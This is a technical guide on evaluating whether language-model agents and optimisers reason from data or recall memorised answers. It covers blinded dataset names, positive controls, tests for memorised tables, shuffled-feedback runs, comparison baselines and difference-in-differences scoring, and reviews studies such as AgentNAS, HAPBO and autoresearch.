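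A system that has to name a dataset will usually name something, so the tester needs to know how often it is wrong. The tester can ask the same question about freshly generated tables, which have no true name, to see how often the system claims to recognise data it cannot have seen.

### Seven tasks called TASK_X

Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, on seven of the eight architecture-search datasets. They left out Isabella, the music dataset, because the rights holder does not permit redistribution. They called the task TASK_X and gave the system the shapes of the input and output, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) and whether a lower score was better. The system could still run code on the data, and it often guessed in its reports what the data was.

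The table shows these guesses and the test error in per cent. ResNet-18 is a standard residual network. The next column shows the best result from six conventional search methods for each dataset. For four datasets, the researchers also ran AgentNAS without blinding.

| Dataset | Guess while blind | ResNet-18 | Best conventional search | AgentNAS, blind | AgentNAS, not blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
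| AddNIST | Colour images of single handwritten digits | 6.64 | 2.09 | 2.42 | 0.88 |
| MultNIST | The same | 8.64 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.03 |
| CIFARTile | Ordinary photographs in four classes | 52.87 | 7.72 | 8.48 | – |
| Language | Sequences of 24 symbols | 7.84 | 7.57 | 0.49 | – |
| Gutenberg | Body poses, sensor readings or game positions | 56.68 | 50.88 | 44.17 | 43.93 |
| GeoClassing | A variant of CIFAR-10 or a similar photo collection | 9.92 | 3.97 | 0.97 | – |
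| Chesseract | Outcomes of chess games | 40.65 | 31.17 | 31.39 | 35.34 |

Blind AgentNAS had an average error of 13.06% over the seven datasets, compared with 15.04% for the best conventional search and 26.18% for ResNet-18. It identified the true domain only for the chess data, where it worked out that the 12 channels stood for six types of piece for each of two players.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the good results on misidentified tasks came more from refining designs on the data than from knowing the domain. GeoClassing is weak evidence for this because similar networks work well on satellite and ordinary photographs. A system that mistook one for the other could still recall a good design.

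CIFARTile is better evidence. The first network that the system managed to train on it had an error of 69.64%, compared with 75% for guessing. When the researchers fixed that architecture and let the system tune only the training settings, 160 trials reduced the error to 57.23%. The same number of trials reduced it to 11.20% when the system could also change the architecture. The system had missed the tile structure, so the improvement must have come largely from the scores of its trial runs. However, random search among conventional architectures also reaches a low error on this dataset, about 9%.

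The input in Language looks like an image, but the system recognised it as a sequence, apparently by examining the data, and recommended one-dimensional models. The first network it trained had an error of 0.32%, lower than the final 0.49%. But both figures come from a lucky run. Over ten runs, the final error averaged 2.10%, about the same as the best earlier published result, 2.08%.

### What changed when the system knew the domain

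Without blinding, the error fell from 2.42% to 0.88% on AddNIST, about what the expert design described earlier would achieve, and from 3.53% to 1.03% on MultNIST. The information about the digits and the arithmetic probably led to a better design, but a system that knows the datasets' names may also recall published work on them. A third condition would help to separate these explanations. In it, the tester would explain that each channel contains a digit but leave out the dataset's name and change the arithmetic.

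On Gutenberg, knowing the domain made almost no difference. On Chesseract, the error was nearly four percentage points higher when the system knew the domain, which Jeong and colleagues found the most surprising result. They read the logs and found that the blinded system had systematically tried a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a transformer and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) before recommending an architecture. When it knew the domain, it skipped this step and recommended a design based on what it knew about chess. They saw a similar tendency on tasks where knowing the domain helped.

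The difference in error on Chesseract is probably due to chance. Ten blind runs had an average error of 34.59%, with a standard deviation of 2.82 points, and the single run without blinding, at 35.34%, was within one standard deviation of that average. The blind run used in the comparison was one of the better ones. Blinding also failed on this dataset because the system worked out that it was looking at chess, so the comparison is between a system that was told the domain and one that worked it out.

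The change in exploration is more interesting than the change in error, although the researchers do not count how often it occurred. A system that stops examining the data once it knows the domain is relying more on recall, even if its score improves, as it did on AddNIST. A tester could measure this by counting, with and without blinding, how many kinds of model the system tries before it chooses a design.

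### A best guess without data

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. In *HAPBO*, Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) add a step before the search, in which they ask a language model once where good settings are likely to be. A program turns the answer into a map that steers the search towards those regions. The method would look better than it is if the language model had memorised the best settings for the public benchmarks.

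To check for this, the researchers gave the language model a description of each task and asked for its single best guess, from prior knowledge alone. They scored the guess by how much of the headroom it recovered:

recovered share = (guess − average) / (best − average)

Here "guess" is the score of the guessed settings, and "average" and "best" are the average and best scores across all the settings in the benchmark's grid. If the average accuracy is 80% and the best is 90%, a guess that reaches 86% recovers 60% of the headroom. A guess that only matches the average recovers none of it, and a worse guess gets a negative share.

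On eight tasks that involved tuning random forests, average settings already did well, so dividing the guess's score by the best score would misleadingly suggest that the system recalled the answer. The guesses reached 94% of the best score on average but recovered only 48% of the gap between average settings and the best score.

On 40 such tuning tasks from HPOBench, a public benchmark, the open model Qwen3.5-122B recovered between 48% and 68%, depending on the type of model being tuned. On maps of how rats' muscles respond to stimulation of the motor cortex, its guesses were worse than average, with a recovered share of −12%. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus recovered 65%, 74% and 76% on the tuning tasks. The higher shares could reflect better general knowledge of how to tune models or some memory of the results, and the recovered share alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

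Giroux and colleagues therefore also read the models' reasoning. They counted an answer as recall only if the model both named the benchmark and stated its best settings. None of the 400 answers on the tuning tasks met this standard, though three showed partial evidence. This strict standard would miss a model that used remembered settings without mentioning their source. Checking the reasoning for a benchmark's name can give good evidence that the model recognised it, but only weak evidence that it did not.

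On a solar power plant design task, the blind guess recovered 98% of the headroom, but it could have done so without any memory of the answer. The guess's raw score, before subtracting the average, was also 98% of the best result, so the average design must have been far worse than the best, perhaps because many designs broke the task's constraints. Random search with a small number of trials got within about 4% of HAPBO's result, so a design that satisfies the constraints may often score close to the best.

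### Naming the task as a positive control

If a model's blind guess misses the best answer, the model may never have known the answer, or it may have known it but failed to recognise the task. The question may also be a poor way of getting the answer out of the model. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs a positive control, a condition in which the model should recall the answer if it knows it. The tester can create this condition by naming the task.

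Giroux and colleagues did this with four mathematical functions commonly used to test optimisation methods. In the blind condition, they moved each function's optimum and removed its name. They instead gave the model the formula of an altered function, whose values had a correlation of about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 with those of the true one. The table below gives the recovered share in per cent, and the number after each function's name is its number of variables.

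| Function | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.1 | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann-6 | 86 | 7 | −3 | 100 |
| Styblinski–Tang-7 | 98 | 41 | −370 | 100 |
| Levy-10 | 99 | 73 | −118 | 100 |
| Ackley-15 | 97 | 6 | −1 | 100 |

When the researchers named each function, the model gave the exact textbook answer, so it had clearly learned all four answers and the question could elicit them. Without the names, its guesses were only as accurate as the formula it received.

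Ackley is the most informative case because blinding failed there. The model recognised the family of functions from the formula at all three levels of correlation, but its guess still followed the altered formula. Submitting the textbook answer would have given a distance of zero from that answer. The actual distance was 0.23 at the highest correlation, where the guess hit the true optimum, and 0.50 at the lowest. Recognition and recall are therefore separate outcomes, and a tester should record both. Discarding every run in which the system recognises the task would exclude cases like this one, where it still worked from the information it was given.

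The researchers report this control only for the four functions, not for the tuning tasks. Ackley's textbook optimum has a zero in every position, which is far easier to remember than the best row in a large table of tuning results. Naming HPOBench in the prompt would provide the missing evidence. If the recovered share stayed at about 60%, the model probably had no answer to recall. If it rose to 100%, blinding had prevented the recall.

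They did, however, build another benchmark whose best settings no model could have memorised, because the results were in no public text. They designed a small convolutional network and trained it with all 750 combinations of six learning rates and five values each of channel width, dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They scored each configuration by its average validation accuracy over several random seeds, on a fixed small sample of images. Although the language model could contribute only general know-how, HAPBO still came closest to the best configuration, ahead of methods that search without any prior knowledge.

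The language model's advice was evidently useful without a memorised answer, but the model gave it before any trial, so it was not reasoning from data. A tester with such a benchmark should also compute the share that blind guesses recover on it. If that share is also about 60%, know-how alone could account for the results on the public tuning tasks.

### Tests for memorised tables

Testers often use real tables alongside generated ones and need to know which of them the system has already seen. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) presents an early set of tests for this, which comes with the software tabmemcheck. In the header test, the tester shows a model the beginning of a table and asks it to continue. In one example, the prompt contains the first rows of Adult, a well-known census table, and breaks off in the middle of the word "Handlers-cleaners". The model completes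 the word and the row, then continues with the next rows, including six-digit numbers that it could hardly have guessed. In other tests, the model has to supply a whole row or one missing value. The paper reports that language models had memorised many popular tables word for word, and that they made better predictions on tables from the training data than on newer ones.

A model can contain a lot of information about a table without being able to reproduce it. In 2025, Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen proposed separate tests for knowledge of a table and memorisation of it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, found that none of six models could complete a single row of the Adult dataset in 250 attempts. They then used multiple-choice questions, which are easier. Some questions hid about 20% of a row's columns and offered five sets of values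 to fill them. Others showed five complete rows, only one of which was real. The questions favoured unusual rows, which are harder to guess from general statistics.

The researchers asked matching questions about four versions of each table:

- The real version keeps the original names and values.
- A second version draws each column independently, which preserves how common each value is but destroys the connections within a row.
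- In the swapped version, every category takes the place of another, and numerical columns run in reverse.
- The obfuscated version replaces column names and categories with codes.

Four of eight public tables showed contamination: Adult, Titanic, Iris and a table of credit card defaults. A synthetic table added as a check showed none. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of contamination.

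Their rule counts a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real version, which seems too lenient. The wrong options come from the range of values in each column, so a model can beat chance by choosing common values. The researchers include two baselines that use such statistics. Beating those is stronger evidence, but general knowledge can still help. For example, someone listed as a husband in the census is almost certainly male, which a model can infer without having seen the table. Accuracy on Titanic fell sharply in the swapped and obfuscated versions, but these versions also make such general knowledge harder to use. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result does not show that a model has never seen a table. They found no sign of contamination for a mushroom dataset that has been public for decades.

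*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tests for recall by removing every row of one class from the training examples and asking for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from the examples never predicts the missing class, so it scores zero, as all eight conventional classifiers in the paper did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the original labels of Iris and a breast cancer table almost perfectly, and those of two other tables to a large extent. Memorisation is the likely explanation, but a language model might also infer that a class is missing because some rows look unlike all the examples or because the class numbers have a gap. Running the same test on a freshly generated table would show whether it can do this without having memorised the table.

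It also helps to check such tests on a model whose training data the tester controls. Capano and Böhler (2026) did this in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, using a model built for tables. After training it repeatedly on the same rows, they found moderate signs of memorisation in 8 of 10 tasks, but these signs largely disappeared under realistic training conditions. A model may therefore have seen a table without retaining enough for a test to detect.

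Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, could search the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables, because its developers had released the data with the model. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on a table about women's employment, and all 753 test rows were in its training data with their labels. Some column names differed slightly between the two copies, such as "k618" and "kids618", so a search for exact matches of both rows and column names could have missed them.

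In another task, the model had to name the day of the week on which an exercise session took place. The exercise table was not in the training data, but when the researchers looked up one date, they found 844 records in unrelated tables that paired it with the right weekday. The model could therefore have answered from memory without having seen the test. Replacing the column names with numbers would not have prevented this, because dates are recognisable whatever the column is called. The tester would have to remove the dates or replace them with invented ones.

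Gorla and Puduppully also tuned the same base model to follow general instructions, without using any tables. It reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks, which they take as evidence that most of the performance comes from following instructions. This figure overstates the similarity between the models, because always predicting the most common class would achieve much of the same accuracy. Tabula-8B beat that simple rule by 6.5 percentage points on average, while the instruction-tuned model beat it by 1.6, only about 25% of Tabula-8B's gain. But much of Tabula-8B's gain came from contaminated tables.

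### What blinding takes away

A serious objection to blinding is that it prevents the system from asking what the columns mean, as a good engineer would before choosing a model. A system that does badly on unnamed columns may still be able to reason about data whose meaning it knows. The gains on AddNIST and MultNIST suggest that such information can help a lot. Giroux and colleagues found the same on the muscle-response maps. The language model's own advice did not improve on ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but after the researchers added one informative sentence from an expert, the search needed less than half as many trials to reach the same level.

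*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) compared models' results on tables with original column names, such as "Age", and with masked ones, such as "Feature 2". The names also made a difference on newer tables and on two synthetic ones whose rows could not have been in the models' training data, so memorised rows are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meaningful names seem to help partly because they let a model use general knowledge.

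The best response is to test the system with both a blind and an informed description. In the points task described earlier, for example, the blind description would be "64 numeric columns, two classes", and the informed one would add that each row contains 32 points in a plane, in random order. A system that finds the right design only with the informed description can match a method to a known kind of problem but did not discover the structure from the data. If it succeeds with both descriptions, it can do both of these things. If it succeeds only with the blind one, the extra information in the informed description may have led it to stop exploring too early.

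On a public dataset, the informed condition may also let the system recall published answers. A fictitious counterpart with the same meaning, as in the reading study described earlier, keeps the useful information without leaving published answers to recall.

The tester should run each condition several times, because differences between single runs are often due to chance. Given the variation Jeong and colleagues found on Chesseract, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, as large as the gap they reported. With ten runs in each condition, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, so a gap of about 4 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

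## Choosing the comparison runs

A score on generated data is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. Suppose a system reaches 86% on the points task, where each row holds 32 points in a plane and the ceiling is about 96%. If its default design, boosted trees, stays near 50% on the same table, the system has found something that the default misses. If random search over a few types of model also reaches 86%, trial and error is enough to find it.

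The table lists seven runs to compare with the full run, in which the system has the data and the true scores of its trials.

| Comparison run | What the tester does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Default design | Trains the system's default as it stands | What the system added to its first idea |
| No data | Gives only the description and asks for as many designs as in the full run | The value of evidence, as opposed to extra guesses |
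| Shuffled feedback | Attaches each score to the wrong design | Whether the system used the scores |
| Random search | Draws designs at random, with the same number of trials | Whether the system did better than chance |
| Classical optimiser | Runs a conventional search algorithm, with the same number of trials | How well the system searched |
| Tuned standard method | Carefully tunes boosted trees or a similar method | Whether the task needed an unusual design |
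| Best design | Trains the design that suits the generator | How much the system missed |

The best design should be trained on the same rows the system receives. The Bayes rate is the limit with unlimited data, so part of the gap to it may come from having too few rows, which no design can fix.

### What the starting design contributes

Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, found that a fixed starting design explained most of a language model's apparent lead. They had Claude Haiku choose models and settings for eight public tables. Before the first call to Haiku, their program scored a random forest with ordinary settings, which reached 88.7% in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-back parts of the training data). Random search averaged 83.7% after one trial, so Haiku appeared to start five points ahead before it had proposed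 anything.

Over the rest of the 12 trials, Haiku's proposals added 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on the test data. When random search started from the same forest, Haiku led by 0.20 points after two trials, had lost its lead by the fifth and was 0.37 points behind after the twelfth. On a table called *vehicle*, Haiku's test accuracy stayed at about 73%, the same as the default forest's, while random search reached 82% with 40 trials. Giving Haiku 40 trials as well did not improve its cross-validation score on this table.

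A single default design is also a weak baseline for a system with 20 attempts, because the best of 20 guesses usually beats one guess even if the system learns nothing between them. In the run without data, the system therefore writes all 20 designs in advance, and the tester trains them and keeps the one with the best validation score. Ihle made this kind of comparison between successive and independent attempts on WeirdML.

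In *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose settings for retraining a network that predicts how a physical quantity changes over time. Its first proposal typically beat 91.7% of 60 random ones. The description of the problem influenced this proposal even when it was false. When the researchers described the problem as a wave moving at constant speed instead of a viscous fluid, the median learning rate in the first proposal doubled, whichever of the two the network actually had to predict. However, the change in description had a detectable effect on only one of 12 settings.

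### Attaching the scores to the wrong designs

A shuffled-feedback run gives the system the usual scores but pairs each with the wrong design. This removes the connection between scores and designs without changing the scores' average or spread. A system that learns from its trials should do worse in this run than with correctly matched scores.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tried this with language models that chose which genes to switch off in cells. In each of five rounds, a model picked 128 of more than 18,000 genes, looking for those with a strong effect. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53.1 such genes when given true results and 54.1 when given shuffled ones, while random picks would have found about 31. The model evidently benefited from its knowledge of genes but not from the results of its own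 experiments.

Newer models do use feedback. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), researchers kept the list of genes a model had tried but hid which had a strong effect, and every language model tested did worse. Hiding results is milder than shuffling them, because it leaves a system with its prior knowledge, whereas shuffled results can mislead it. A system that trusts its feedback may therefore do worse with shuffled results than with none.

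Chan and Mora Jimenez found a version of the test that requires no further training runs. They took a recorded search, rebuilt the prompt from one point in it, shuffled the past scores and asked only for the next proposal. They measured how far this proposal moved by comparing its 12 settings with those of the recorded one. The distance is the average difference across the settings, where numerical differences are measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and a categorical setting counts as 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not. Changing one categorical setting alone therefore gives a distance of 1/12, or 0.083.

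A language model's answers vary from one request to the next, and any edit to the prompt might change them. As a control, the researchers rewrote each score in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2. This changed more characters than shuffling but had no measurable effect on the proposals. Shuffling moved the proposals 0.085 further than the control, about one category's worth, and the effect had the same sign in all 18 searches. The searches covered six problems, so the researchers put the probability of this agreement occurring by chance at (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

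The result shows that the model responded to the scores but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it responded well. With generated data, the tester can also check whether it responded well, because they know which design change the evidence supports.

Comparing final scores takes many more runs. In *FGSS-BO* (2026), the final result over six pairs of runs was slightly better with true feedback than with shuffled feedback, but the difference was 0.0275 with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.085. If the difference and variation stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only after about 24 pairs. The shuffling also affected only one component of the system, while others kept the true history, so a small effect would not have meant that the whole system ignored its feedback.

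Agents that run their own code can defeat the shuffling by computing the scores themselves. To prevent this, the tester has to make the validation data inaccessible and shuffle the labels in whatever data the agent can explore. Any summary in the prompt, such as the best score so far, must also match the shuffled history, or the agent will see the contradiction.

### Reading the runs together

| Outcome | Likely reading |
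|---|---|
| The full run only matches the default design | The system gained nothing from the evidence, or the default already suits the task |
| The full run beats the default but only matches the run without data | Extra guesses helped, and the evidence did not |
| True and shuffled feedback give equal results | The system did not use the scores |
| Shuffled feedback gives worse results than no feedback | The system trusted the scores, and false ones misled it |
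| True feedback beats shuffled feedback, but random search does as well as the full run | The system used the scores, but no better than trial and error would |
| A classical optimiser beats the system with equal trials and the same choices | The system searches less well, though it may still learn from the data directly |
| Tuned boosted trees match the system | The task did not call for an unusual design |
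| The run without data comes close to the best design | The description gave the answer away, or the right design is a familiar one |
| The full run comes close to the best design, and every other run falls well short | The system probably fitted its design to the evidence |

Equal results can also mean that the tester made too few runs or that the first design left no room for improvement. A system that read the structure correctly from the data might submit the right design at once, and shuffling its scores would then change nothing. The run without data distinguishes this case from recall, because such a system could not find the design without the data.

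### Fifty trials on functions without names

Searching well is a different skill from starting with good ideas. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking language models to minimise functions they could not identify. At each step, the model was given the permitted range of each variable and all its earlier attempts with their scores, and proposed one new point. The model and CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, each had 50 trials. CMA-ES draws points from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that did well.

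The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the average number of problems on which each side found the lower value, and the share of the search space its attempts covered.

| Problems | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 composed functions of two variables | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems with two unknowns | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
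| 48 benchmark functions of two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 benchmark functions of five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

Redko and colleagues explain the pattern by greedy search, in which the model refines its best point so far and rarely looks elsewhere. This is enough for the composed functions, which have many low points. These functions are probably easier still because the researchers scored each point by the absolute value of a random formula that combines powers and waves. Wherever the formula changes sign, it is zero along a whole curve, and every point on the curve is a perfect answer. But in the physical tasks, the model has to recover two hidden numbers, such as the strength and frequency of an oscillation, and small steps from a wrong frequency may never lead to the right one.

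More trials did not help the language models catch up with CMA-ES. On the five-variable functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 won 12 of 48 comparisons after 50 trials and only 5 after 100. However, the models sometimes searched more widely. On the composed functions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% of the space, more than CMA-ES, and won 89 of 100 comparisons.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model ten random points on a bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closer to the best of the ten than to any other, even when the prompt told the model to optimise like a Bayesian optimiser, which would also explore uncertain regions. But searching near the best point is a sensible way to find the bottom of a bowl. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) also describes successful language-model optimisers as local refiners, which make frequent small improvements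 to earlier solutions.

A model that searches around its best point is also using feedback, since it needs the scores to identify that point. The losses to CMA-ES are therefore evidence that the models explore poorly, not that they fail to use feedback.

### Unusual sizes and a rare language

Redko and colleagues also had models write kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. They compared CUDA, a common language for this purpose, with TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code. An agent had up to five rounds to write a kernel, receive a diagnosis and revise it.

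The share of correct kernels generally rose in CUDA and fell in TVM IR over the rounds. For gpt-oss-120b, on the harder problems with small inputs, it rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA and fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The researchers take this as a sign that feedback helps only where a model has strong prior knowledge, but they concede that the two tasks differed in more than the language. In TVM IR, the agent started from a working program and could break it, whereas in CUDA it had to translate the program first.

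The comparison with a classical method also depended on familiarity. MetaSchedule, an optimiser that learns from the measured speed of kernel variants, performed about as well as the agent in TVM IR at the benchmark's original input sizes. When the researchers made the inputs much smaller, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model.

A separate experiment comes closer to the definition of recall used here. Two models wrote CUDA kernels for three operations at ten input sizes, with the size stated in the prompt. They mostly chose the same internal settings whatever the size. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Explicitly telling the models to consider the size made no measurable difference. The best settings did depend on the size, and the models' usual choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower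 than necessary. The models were given the size but did not change the design to suit it, though they had only one attempt at each kernel and could not measure its speed.

### Tuning a training program or rewriting it

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* program lets a language model edit the code that trains a small language model. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used it to compare nine methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, while one agent could rewrite any part of the training code. Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training time and starting from Karpathy's settings. Those settings score about 0.991 bits per byte, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

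| Method | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| TPE, a classical optimiser | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

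The agent that chose among the 14 settings barely improved on its starting point and did worse than random search. Its proposals also varied far less than those of any other method. Without the random-search run, a tester could have mistaken the agent's small gain for the largest gain possible with these settings.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, even with Opus. That conclusion is hard to defend for Opus, which trailed TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs. However, Opus did not beat TPE even though it could change more than TPE could.

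Centaur is a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes every trial, and a language model that sees CMA-ES's state can override 30% of the proposals. It did better than CMA-ES or the same language model alone. When the researchers raised the language model's share to 80%, Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B fell to 0.9902. In this experiment, the language models apparently contributed useful knowledge about training, and CMA-ES contributed a better search.

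### Whether agents search architectures or tune settings

An agent that changes only learning rates would fail the design tasks described earlier, which require changing the architecture. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, examined whether agents do more than tune hyperparameters, using 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The agents built models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They chose one of six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into features), one of five temporal encoders (which process the sequence of features), and the training settings.

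Li grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder, and found that differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variation in the results. The share was 50% when each group contributed only ten experiments. Li reads this as evidence of genuine architecture search, but the analysis measures how much architecture matters for the score, not how the agents chose it. If one backbone is much better than the rest, random choices will produce a high share too. In the second dataset, for example, the share was 75% in 31 experiments whose configurations Li drew at random.

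A comparison with random search is more relevant, but Li's version favours the agents. After 50 experiments, the agents' best result was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for freshly drawn random configurations. The count starts after the last of several software repairs, by which time the agents had already seen thousands of results and found the best backbone. Both figures exceed the paper's headline result of 0.9245, so they are hard to interpret as absolute scores. Li's other version of random search drew from configurations the agents had already chosen, so it cannot show what random search would achieve by itself.

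The software faults accidentally tested how the agents used feedback. For much of the project, the program ignored the agents' choice of loss function and of pooling, the step that merges features from different frames. The scores therefore did not depend on these choices, yet humans had to find the faults. A tester can run this check deliberately by including a setting that does nothing and seeing whether the agent reports an effect.

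A better test of whether an agent searches architectures would record each change of architecture and whether the preceding results supported it. The instructions also matter, because Li's agents were told to keep their proposals diverse, which accounts for some of their exploration.

### More effort and more data

In a factorial experiment, the tester runs every combination of conditions, so each run contributes to several comparisons. Varying one condition at a time uses many runs and can miss combinations that matter. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a factorial experiment with two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents built models of people playing a word game in a network, either to predict a player's next action or to simulate a whole session.

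The 144 runs covered every combination of two agents, two tasks, two metrics for each task, three levels of reasoning effort, three ways of splitting the data, and two amounts of training data (all or half). Of these runs, 140 were valid. From the lowest to the highest effort level, median token use, excluding text already processed, rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. But effort had no significant effect on the metric the agents were trying to improve, after correction for testing four combinations of task and metric.

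Full data clearly helped in only one of these four combinations, a simulation that had to reproduce statistics about individual players. The agents may still have used the data in the other three, since half the data may reveal the same structure as all of it. A gain from full data also doesn't rule out recall, because even a remembered design usually improves with more rows to train on. To test for recall, the tester needs a run in which the system chooses a design without seeing any data, and the design is then trained on all of it.

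He and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not directly measure how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. A smaller experiment with repeats would suit a test of recall better. It could combine two versions of the data with true or shuffled feedback and blind or informed descriptions. Ten repeats of each of the eight combinations would make 80 runs.

### What makes a comparison fair

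One method can have more information than another even when both get the same number of trials. Chan and Mora Jimenez gave each method 20 trials, and the language model beat random search in all 36 matched comparisons and TPE in 35. But the model also received a description of the problem and the training curves from each trial, while TPE received only settings and scores. TPE normally makes its first ten trials at random, so with ten trials or fewer it is no better than random search. The researchers reduced the number of random trials to five and, on two of the problems, gave TPE 25 trials, but the language model still did better.

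Equal computing time has the opposite weakness, because failed trials use little of it. In the *autoresearch* comparison, random search completed 568 trials in 24 hours and TPE 317, mainly because over half of random search's trials ran out of memory and stopped early. Ferreira and colleagues also did not count the time the language models took to write proposals. Comparing by cost gives another ranking. He and colleagues estimate a median cost of $0.60 for a Codex run and $4.19 for a Claude Code run, with models of similar quality. A tester can fix the number of trials, which is the most relevant limit for a test of reasoning, and also report computing time and cost.

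The methods should also choose from the same designs. A system that can write any program can choose from more good designs than an optimiser with 14 settings, but it also has more ways to fail. If the best design is missing from the optimiser's list, a win for the system shows only that the list was too short. The tester should include the best design, along with the default and several unsuitable ones.

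A better score may also come from the training recipe, such as the learning rate or the length of training, rather than the architecture. The tester can separate the two effects by training each architecture with each recipe. Suppose the default architecture scores 70% with its own recipe and 73% with the system's, while the system's architecture scores 80% with the default recipe and 88% with its own. Changing only the recipe adds 3 points, and changing only the architecture adds 10. The remaining 5 points of the 18-point gain come from combining the two changes. A tester who reported only the final score would attribute all 18 points to the architecture.

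For choosing a tool, the right comparison is between the methods as people would use them. A user who wants a good model has no reason to care whether the first design came from a language model's memory. Taking away that head start may also seem unfair, because classical optimisers get one too. In the *autoresearch* study, researchers set the range of each setting by hand, and every method began from Karpathy's settings.

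A test of reasoning measures what the system does after its first idea, so the other methods should start from that idea too. The tester can use the system's first design as the first trial for random search and the classical optimiser, just as Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the starting forest. Any later lead then has to come from the system's use of the data and scores or from know-how that it did not use at first, which the run without data helps to measure. On a task where the default fails, the shared first design gives little help to any method, and they begin nearly level.

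## Scoring the result and separating novelty from difficulty

A system may score lower on generated data than on a well-known dataset because it recalled a good design for the well-known one, or because the generated data is harder. To separate these causes, the tester needs to run a second method that cannot recall anything on both datasets and check how far its score falls.

### Subtracting the baseline's drop

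Suppose a system's design reaches 92% accuracy on a familiar dataset, and its design for a synthetic one reaches 79%. As a baseline, the tester trains a random forest with fixed settings on both. In per cent:

| | Familiar data | Synthetic data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 92 | 79 | 13 |
| Baseline | 86 | 78 | 8 |
| System's lead | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The forest starts from scratch each time, so its 8-point drop estimates how much harder the synthetic data is. If the system also lost 8 points to difficulty, familiarity could explain the other 5 points of its 13-point drop. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

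Some evidence suggests that the subtraction works as intended. *CleanScore* (2026) trained a model on the public wording of some questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and held other questions back. The training also lowered the model's general performance by about nine points, but this drop caused no detectable change in the paired difference on any set without leaked questions.

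The calculation assumes that a system without recall would lose as many points as the baseline, which can easily be false. Suppose the best achievable accuracy on the synthetic data is 80%. No method can then lead the forest by more than 2 points there, so a system that led by 6 points on the familiar data must lose at least 4 points of that lead. Most of the 5 points would come from this limit on accuracy.

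The assumption is safer when the two tasks are alike. The tester can match the number of rows, columns and classes and the share of wrong labels, then adjust the generator until the forest scores 86% on the synthetic data too. The correction is then zero, so it no longer matters whether a percentage point means the same at 79% as at 92%. The tester should confirm the match on freshly generated rows. *Excess Separability* (2026) matches test questions by how many reference models answer them, and similarly warns that measuring accuracy on the questions used to form the groups produces a gap even without contamination.

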